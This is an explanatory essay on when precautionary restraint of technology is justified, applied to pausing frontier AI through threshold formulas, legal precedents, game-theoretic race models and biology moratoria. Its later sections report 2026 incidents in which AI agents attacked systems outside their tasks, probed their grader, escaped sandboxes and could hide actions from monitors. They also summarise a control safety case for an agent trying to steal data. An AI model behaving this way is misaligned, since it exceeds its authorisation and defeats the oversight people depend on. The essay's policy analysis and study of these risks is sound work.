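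| ***H* is 5 times *B*** | She restrains 14 per cent of safe technologies and misses 54 per cent of harmful ones | She restrains 4.5 per cent of safe technologies and misses 9.6 per cent of harmful ones |

In the top row, restraining everything without a test would lose an average of 0.9*B* per technology, and the weak test reduces the loss only to 0.89*B*. The strong test reduces it to about a third of *B*, mostly because the regulator can permit three-quarters of the safe technologies. So someone who is very worried about a technology has as much reason to want better tests as someone who is eager to use it.

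If people think a test is worthless, its results cannot change their minds. In this example, those who put *H* at 100 times *B* would restrain every technology, while those who put it at five times *B* would permit them all. Distrust of AI safety research could similarly divide the public into people who want to stop everything and people who want no restrictions.

### Different thresholds for different diseases

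Drug regulators have held most trials to a fixed standard, usually one that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of meeting by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that trial designers took such conventions from other industries, particularly manufacturing. They question whether wrongly rejecting a good product in a factory should count the same as wrongly rejecting a drug that dying patients need.

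*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the analysis, calculated thresholds for 25 of the deadliest diseases. It used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. The best threshold for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than usual.

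The difference comes from what patients stand to lose. The working paper gives a five-year survival rate of 1 per cent for people with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer, so missing an effective drug would usually harm them more than trying a useless one. Montazerhodjat and Lo also count the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and recommend larger trials when more people will eventually take the drug.

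A threshold of 25 per cent means that a useless drug has a 25 per cent chance of passing, not that an approved drug has a 75 per cent chance of working. Suppose 100 drugs are tested and ten are effective. About 22 useless drugs would pass, along with at most 10 effective ones. Patients might still accept those odds if they had no other treatment, but they would need to know them. The result also depends on how people value side effects, and a dying patient may care less about them than a company that fears lawsuits.

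American regulators have begun to discuss this approach. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft with no legal force, keeps 2.5 per cent as the usual standard for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier evidence, its other options include minimising the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and failing to approve effective ones, taking account of how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

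The calculation can also be reversed to infer how bad someone considers a catastrophe from the risk they would accept. Someone who would accept at most a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from an AI launch is treating the catastrophe as 19 times as bad as losing the launch's benefits. If that person also says that extinction would be thousands of times worse than delay, the two judgements conflict.

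### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who has to supply the evidence, and therefore who loses if there isn't enough. The standard of proof determines how much evidence they need. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases in England and the United States, the person who sues also has the burden, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

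Wrongly banning the scanning tool would lose three times as many lives as rightly banning it would save, so a ban is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 75 per cent. If the tests can't show whether it is, hospitals may use the tool when the regulator has the burden of proof but not when the company has it, even though the standard is the same.

For threats of ruin, Taleb and colleagues would require the people who propose a technology to show that it won't do the harm, unless scientists are already nearly certain that it is safe. Demanding near-certainty is consistent with the threshold formula for these threats because *H* is enormous, but it would not be for a faulty scanning tool.

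Some opponents of an AI pause say its supporters bear the burden of proof, because governments don't pause most new technologies. Critics answer that a pause is justified if it is expected to do even slightly more good than harm. The opponents reply that such calculations leave things out. For example, if an adviser told a ruler that censoring a professor would do slightly more good than harm, the ruler should suspect that the adviser had forgotten how other professors would react.

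This is a good reason to distrust a narrow margin. But people who know that a calculation omits some benefits of freedom should add an estimate of those benefits to *B*. Demanding a large margin as well would then count them twice. The fact that governments never paused bicycles is also weak evidence about a technology that might do far more harm.

One practical reason to give developers much of the burden of proof is that they have the models, the test records and the staff who understand them, so they can usually produce evidence more cheaply than a government can. If the government had to prove danger without access to any of this, a company would have a reason not to look for problems. But a company that had to prove safety would be tempted to choose tests its product will pass, so outsiders should help choose the tests.

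### From possibility to observed harm

People who ask for evidence of danger may have very different standards in mind. The table ranks four standards from weakest to strongest and applies them to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and to loss of control over AI.

| Standard | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare possibility** | Any new chemical might do unknown damage | Nobody can prove that a future system will remain under control |
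| **Plausible mechanism** | In 1974 chemists explained how CFCs could release chlorine that destroys ozone | A system pursuing a goal may resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal |
| **Measured precursors** | In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica | Agents in tests attack computers that nobody asked them to attack |
| **Observed harm** | More people develop skin cancer | People lose control of a powerful system and cannot regain it |

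The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when scientists had a plausible mechanism for ozone damage but had not yet discovered the ozone hole. Manufacturers had cheap substitutes, so little would have been lost if the concern had proved wrong. Governments agreed on much more expensive worldwide controls in 1987, after the hole was discovered. The threshold formula supports this order because it requires less evidence for measures that sacrifice less.

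Restrictions on AI likewise need not all meet the same standard of evidence. A plausible mechanism for harm may be enough to justify mandatory monitoring, while a long halt should require stronger evidence. Waiting for observed harm is sensible for a fault that hospitals can correct, but not for human extinction.

European judges considered a similar question in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger to public health.

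The court ruled that authorities may not base a precaution on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. Critics of precaution usually cite this part of the judgment. But the court also held that authorities may act before science has fully established a danger, as long as the available data adequately support the concern. They may depart from their advisers' opinion if they give scientific reasons of comparable weight. The judges found that the EU had met these requirements, and Pfizer lost. In terms of the table, the law required more than a bare possibility but less than observed harm.

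*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that because the science on AI's threat to humanity is unsettled, the threat could, in theory, fall within the scope of precautionary regulation. It criticizes opponents for using the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. Under the Pfizer test, uncertainty alone would not be enough to decide the matter for either side. Supporters of a restriction would need data showing that the danger is more than conjecture.

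### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can gain new abilities so quickly that governments may have to act before they have much evidence about the risks. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society unprepared. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma: early warning systems that trigger protective measures when new evidence appears, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

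In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) want scientific understanding to guide regulation and also want regulation to produce more evidence. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers who look for faults, and monitor the harm AI does after release.

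Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave less evidence than familiar ones, and companies control much of the information about their own systems. Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more proof in order to delay regulation. The paper lists 15 goals for rules that would help people discover risks, such as requiring developers to keep records and report incidents.

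Both papers therefore support rules that produce evidence. These rules sacrifice little, so their threshold is low, and their results would be useful whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous. The harder disagreement is about what to do before the evidence arrives. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that governments may have to settle for good-enough decisions based on incomplete information from early in a technology's development. It argues that when AI systems are closely connected to each other and to the rest of society, one failure can set off others, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour precaution. The connections increase *H*, which lowers the threshold, but governments still need some idea of *p*.

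In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to calculate them. They oppose drastic restrictions that rest on such estimates, and prefer policies that make society more resilient and would be useful whichever of many predictions proves right. They also warn that keeping advanced AI in a few hands could create new dangers.

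*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) raises a similar problem about when to protect AI systems. Some philosophers want people to protect a system once the chance that it can suffer passes a certain threshold. McClelland objects that any estimate of that chance would have a large margin of error, so people often couldn't tell whether a system had passed the threshold.

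The objection is serious, but it affects some policies more than others. Suppose reasonable estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from 0.1 to 20 per cent. If *H* is 100 times *B*, the threshold of about 1 per cent lies inside this range, and the formula gives no clear answer. A reporting rule might sacrifice so little that *H* is 10,000 times *B*. Its threshold would be about 0.01 per cent, below the whole range, so the government should adopt it. A halt might sacrifice so much that *H* is only three times *B*. Its threshold would be 25 per cent, above the whole range, so the government should reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against measures between these extremes, where the choice depends on a probability estimate that nobody can defend.

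### Incidents, danger levels and safety cases

The incidents of 2026 gave people something to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part and had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the program that graded them worked. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

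Britain's AI Security Institute then measured similar behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's Astra model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model. It attacked them by tampering with software they relied on. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were switched off, so the figure doesn't show how often the released product would do this.

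These are measured precursors, but their weight as evidence depends on how much more likely they are if developers will eventually lose control than if they won't. Suppose someone put the chance of losing control at 5 per cent and thought such incidents were three times as likely if that was going to happen. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. Someone who expected such incidents either way should hardly change his estimate. He might say that early failures help engineers correct their methods, and she might answer that the newer model did worse than the older one.

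Developers have also set their own danger levels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. Under a risk threshold, a company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and if the result is too high, it adds safety measures and estimates again. Under a capability threshold, it tests what a model can do, such as finding unknown weaknesses in well-protected software. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a proxy for it, since a capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them.

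In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest danger level, in cybersecurity. It released the model anyway but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Companies can also change what their thresholds require. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

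A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would make a developer's reasoning easier to check. Nuclear plants and railways have used safety cases for decades. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal data. Testers would make the agent try, and the company would measure how often its defences failed. The company would then have to show that the testers had tried as hard as a real rogue agent could, that the defences would work as well in everyday use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk was cautious.

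Each of these steps could fail, particularly if a model can detect when it is being tested. But a regulator who rejects a safety case can say which step she doubts, which is more useful to the company than hearing that AI is too risky. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Forecasts have not converged in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement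 could outpace the humans* (2026). The two forecasts concern different events, and neither is a probability of disaster. They still matter for restraint because someone who expects dangerous systems in two years has much more reason to slow down now than someone who expects them in 24.

### When one judgement decides

Even well-informed people make mistakes, and the way they combine their judgements can make the mistakes worse. Suppose ten companies are each able to release a dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases it is

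1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65 per cent.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, even if all of them mean well. They recommend that members share their evidence and give weight to each other's views before acting. If release required six of the ten companies to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about one in 7,000. But companies use similar tests and share similar hopes, so their errors are not independent and the improvement would be smaller.

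The curse can also block useful technologies. If any one of ten regulators can block a safe medicine, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that it will be blocked. Requiring everyone's consent therefore makes sense only when a missed hazard would be far worse than a false alarm. For most medicines, the regulators should pool their evidence and decide together.

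People who impose a restraint should also write down beforehand what would lead them to lift it. Otherwise, supporters of the restraint can ask for another test whenever a technology passes one, and opponents can declare any result good enough. For AI agents, a condition might be 300 independent test runs without an unauthorised attack. If the true rate of such attacks were 1 per cent or higher, the chance of passing would be less than 5 per cent. But a rate below 1 per cent might still be far too high for a model that runs millions of times a day. The developer would also have to show that the model didn't detect the tests and behave differently elsewhere, because the condition would otherwise be worthless.

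An expiry date prevents a restraint from continuing just because nobody bothers to end it. Suppose *H* is 100 times the benefit lost in one year. A one-year restraint is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1 per cent. If a ten-year restraint would lose ten times as much benefit and prevent the same harm, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A government that extends a restraint should therefore be able to show more than it had to at the start, either stronger evidence of danger or progress that further waiting would bring.

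If a restraint expires automatically, its supporters must justify it again at each renewal. That suits products whose harm people can notice and reverse. It is riskier when the harm might be permanent, because a company could wait for the deadline or a divided parliament might fail to vote in time. In such cases, a fixed review date is safer if the restraint stays in force until the reviewers publish a decision. The EU's ban on virginiamycin worked somewhat like this. The European Commission had to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, using new research on resistance, and the ban stayed in place in the meantime. From 2006, the EU banned all antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster.

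## Whether a pause can hold

A pause that seems worthwhile in theory can still be a mistake if people won't keep to it. Patients then wait longer for new treatments, while developers who ignore the pause still build the dangerous system. The moral case for a pause therefore depends partly on how likely it is to hold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would prevent 100,000 expected deaths if it held, and that 20,000 people would die because of the delay whether it held or not. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that it holds is above 20 per cent. Now suppose a failed pause would also lead to 30,000 extra deaths, because less careful developers would take the lead. If *q* is the chance that the pause holds, it is worthwhile when

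100,000*q* − 30,000(1 − *q*) > 20,000, that is, when *q* is above about 38 per cent.

A pause that collapses quickly also delays fewer benefits, so these figures make it look worse than it is. The worst failure is a pause that keeps useful products from patients for years while secret projects continue.

### One developer, one country or everyone

Bostrom compares three ways to pause. In the simplest, the leading developer uses some of its lead for safety work. Such a pause requires no new authority and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But it can't last long. Bostrom notes that no developer clearly leads at present and any lead amounts to a few months.

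A national moratorium can last longer because the government stops every developer in the country. But if the moratorium exempts national security, development may move from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. A law that allowed deployment once a system met safety standards might be better in theory, but precise standards would be hard to write.

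A national moratorium also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If safety work halved the risk of catastrophe every year, six months of work would reduce a 20 per cent risk to about 14 per cent, and two years would reduce it to 5 per cent.

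An international prohibition could close these gaps, but only if governments could check that everyone complied. Bostrom also suggests a more modest agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

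### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the list identifies problems to solve rather than proving that a pause would fail.

A pause may move work to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. Countries that sign an agreement may also cheat, or come into conflict because they suspect each other of cheating. Supporters of a pause reply that these are problems with an unsuccessful pause and are no argument against a successful one. That is true, but governments have to decide whether to pause before they know whether the pause will succeed.

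Another danger is that progress jumps when the pause ends. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for five years, but engineers continue to improve chips and algorithms. When the ban ended, developers could use five years of improvements at once, and nobody would have learned from the systems in between. In the extreme case, dangerous AI would run on ordinary home computers, and no government could control it. Supporters of a pause answer that a well-designed halt would also cover computing power and algorithms, and that people could keep learning from existing AI. Such a halt would prevent the jump if governments could stop the research.

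However, stopping the research makes a third problem worse. A government can find large data centres, but to stop people from inventing better algorithms it has to monitor what scientists are working on. Bostrom fears that enforcement could push the world in a totalitarian direction. Supporters of a pause point out that governments control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without having become totalitarian, and argue that large data centres are no harder to control. The comparison works well for data centres but is weaker for algorithms, because a researcher can try out some ideas on a few ordinary machines.

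A temporary halt may also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. It could also happen without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Supporters say a global pause would end once governments agreed that the technology was safe or that the risk was worth taking, but if every government has to agree, the most reluctant one can prolong the halt forever.

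Bostrom worries that a pause could come too early and make people less willing to pause later. Supporters concede that a pause in 2023 might have had this effect, but they think one in 2026 is unlikely to. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, such as attracting more money for safety research.

### A treaty that covers chips and research

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement that tries to solve these problems. The United States and China would lead a coalition, which would expand to include as many countries as possible. The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP):

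- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would check what people used them for. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing AI, and researchers could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

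The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could achieve as much as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today. They think a ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview these people and encourage whistleblowers, and the coalition could respond to violations with sanctions or, if necessary, by disrupting the work.

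The plan depends on several assumptions, including that dangerous AI will continue to require large numbers of specialised chips. It also assumes that the halt begins before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, since the coalition would otherwise have to control the use of AI as well as its training. This second assumption conflicts with Bostrom's preference for a late pause, when researchers could study the finished system. It was also less secure by late 2026, because OpenAI had built a model that it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity.

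The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer in case safety research proves difficult. One possible condition they give for ending the halt is a record of solving alignment problems over several years. They don't specify which problems or how many years, so governments could disagree about whether researchers had met the condition.

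They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. On the risk of abuse, they argue that superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply is serious if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. If superintelligence is still decades away, governments would be taking on intrusive powers long before they needed them.

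The largest obstacle is that neither government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. They reason that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop, because a catastrophe would harm their own countries too.

### Why a shared danger may not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this reasoning with a model of two countries racing to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the investment required, and *D* the harm that a catastrophe would do to each country. The system is safe with probability π, and the country that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. The expected results are

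leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Both countries suffer the catastrophe whichever of them causes it, so the term for *D* cancels when a country compares leading with following. It will prefer to lead whenever

*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π],

however large *D* is. But the leader's own expected result is positive only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, and the winner takes everything. The countries will race if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deploying the system has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region. Doubling *D* raises the higher figure to 51.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a greater danger widens the region.

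A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to race. If it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70 per cent, winning the race prevents an expected loss of 10, which is ten times the investment. It would therefore race even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman.

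The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first country doesn't. If the prize is worth 20, leading has an expected value of −5 and following has −20, so a country that expects its rival to deploy should deploy first. But if neither deploys, both get 0. A country that trusted its rival to wait would have no reason to break the agreement, since deploying would lower its expected value from 0 to −5.

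Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work because they don't change the payoffs. In this example, a pause can work without changing them, as long as each country can verify that the other has stopped. Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the real race has already begun.

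Verification has limits in Tan's model too. If inspectors show that a rival is years from deploying AGI, the leader can take its time, but if they show that the rival is nearly ready, a country that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore suggests that the winner share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent for the countries to wait as long as would be best for both. He also proposes that developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the harm of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still narrow the suicide region.

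Tan's model has only two players and usually assumes the loser gets almost nothing. So far, AI developers have stayed in business after a rival released a better system. If the same were true of AGI, the pressure to race would be weaker than Tan predicts.

### Three pauses in biology

Scientists have sometimes stopped work they were able to do. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

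As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and public agencies paid for most of the research. The people who asked for the pause were leaders in the field and were giving up experiments of their own. They lost little by waiting, because nobody had a product to sell and a conference was already planned.

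Compliance became harder once researchers had a valuable result to compete for. In 1977 several groups were trying to be the first to clone the insulin gene, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that American officials had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

Restraint on heritable human genome editing has been less formal. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

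Scientists from seven countries then proposed a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, which governments never formally adopted. But in 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and that none expressly allowed them. By the end of 2025 no other scientist had publicly reported the birth of a child from an edited embryo. Fear of prosecution and of losing a career probably explains much of this. Restraint also takes little from most couples at risk of passing on a disease, because they can have their embryos screened. If one developer violated a pause on superintelligence, the violation could affect everyone, not only three children as in this case.

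The third case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The molecules of life have a consistent handedness, like left and right gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create or fund them unless new evidence showed that the bacteria were safe. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells themselves but gave up that goal.

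This halt has no end date, and it allows scientists to make mirror-image molecules for drugs. At meetings in 2025, researchers disagreed about whether it should also cover intermediate steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Compliance has been easy so far because a mirror bacterium was thought to be at least a decade away and has no obvious commercial use, so the halt will not be seriously tested unless someone gets close to making one.

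AI resembles these cases in one respect, since only a few organisations can train the most advanced models. But these organisations have much more to lose from a pause than Berg and his colleagues did, because they have already spent enormous sums and sell products that depend on further progress.

### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies paused some work in 2026, mostly on their own and for short periods. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. According to Axios, the company stopped for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

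In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated, as well as a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

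The pause lasted only eleven days, but it had a specific purpose and produced repairs. OpenAI itself decided when those repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this.

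OpenAI also gave up a planned launch. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic also said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. But Semafor reported that under the policy that replaced its earlier pledge, Anthropic would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a company that is level with its rivals gains little safety by stopping alone. However, if every company in a close race adopted the same policy, none would stop.

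Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction will fail to end the race, because the prize for winning remains. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. The incidents made companies pause and led Amodei and Altman to support a slower pace across the industry. But by December the companies had not agreed on a common limit, and OpenAI had resumed its most advanced training.

The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of commitments on safety controls, audits and outside evaluations. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems.

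SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted deadlines under the accord when their representatives met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

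Stronger rules may follow. Jay Clayton, who leads the government's new AI task force, said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that companies are responsible if their products hack into websites, and that he did not want to hold developers back. The task force is due to report in early February 2027, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says it may consider a legal duty to report security breaches. Some Democrats in Congress doubt that the task force will produce enforceable safeguards.

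A duty to report breaches would help governments notice when a company's controls had failed. The auditors could eventually help verify a pause by checking whether companies that had promised to stop training had stopped. But the companies themselves will hire the auditors, and the accord's published commitments don't require anyone to slow down.
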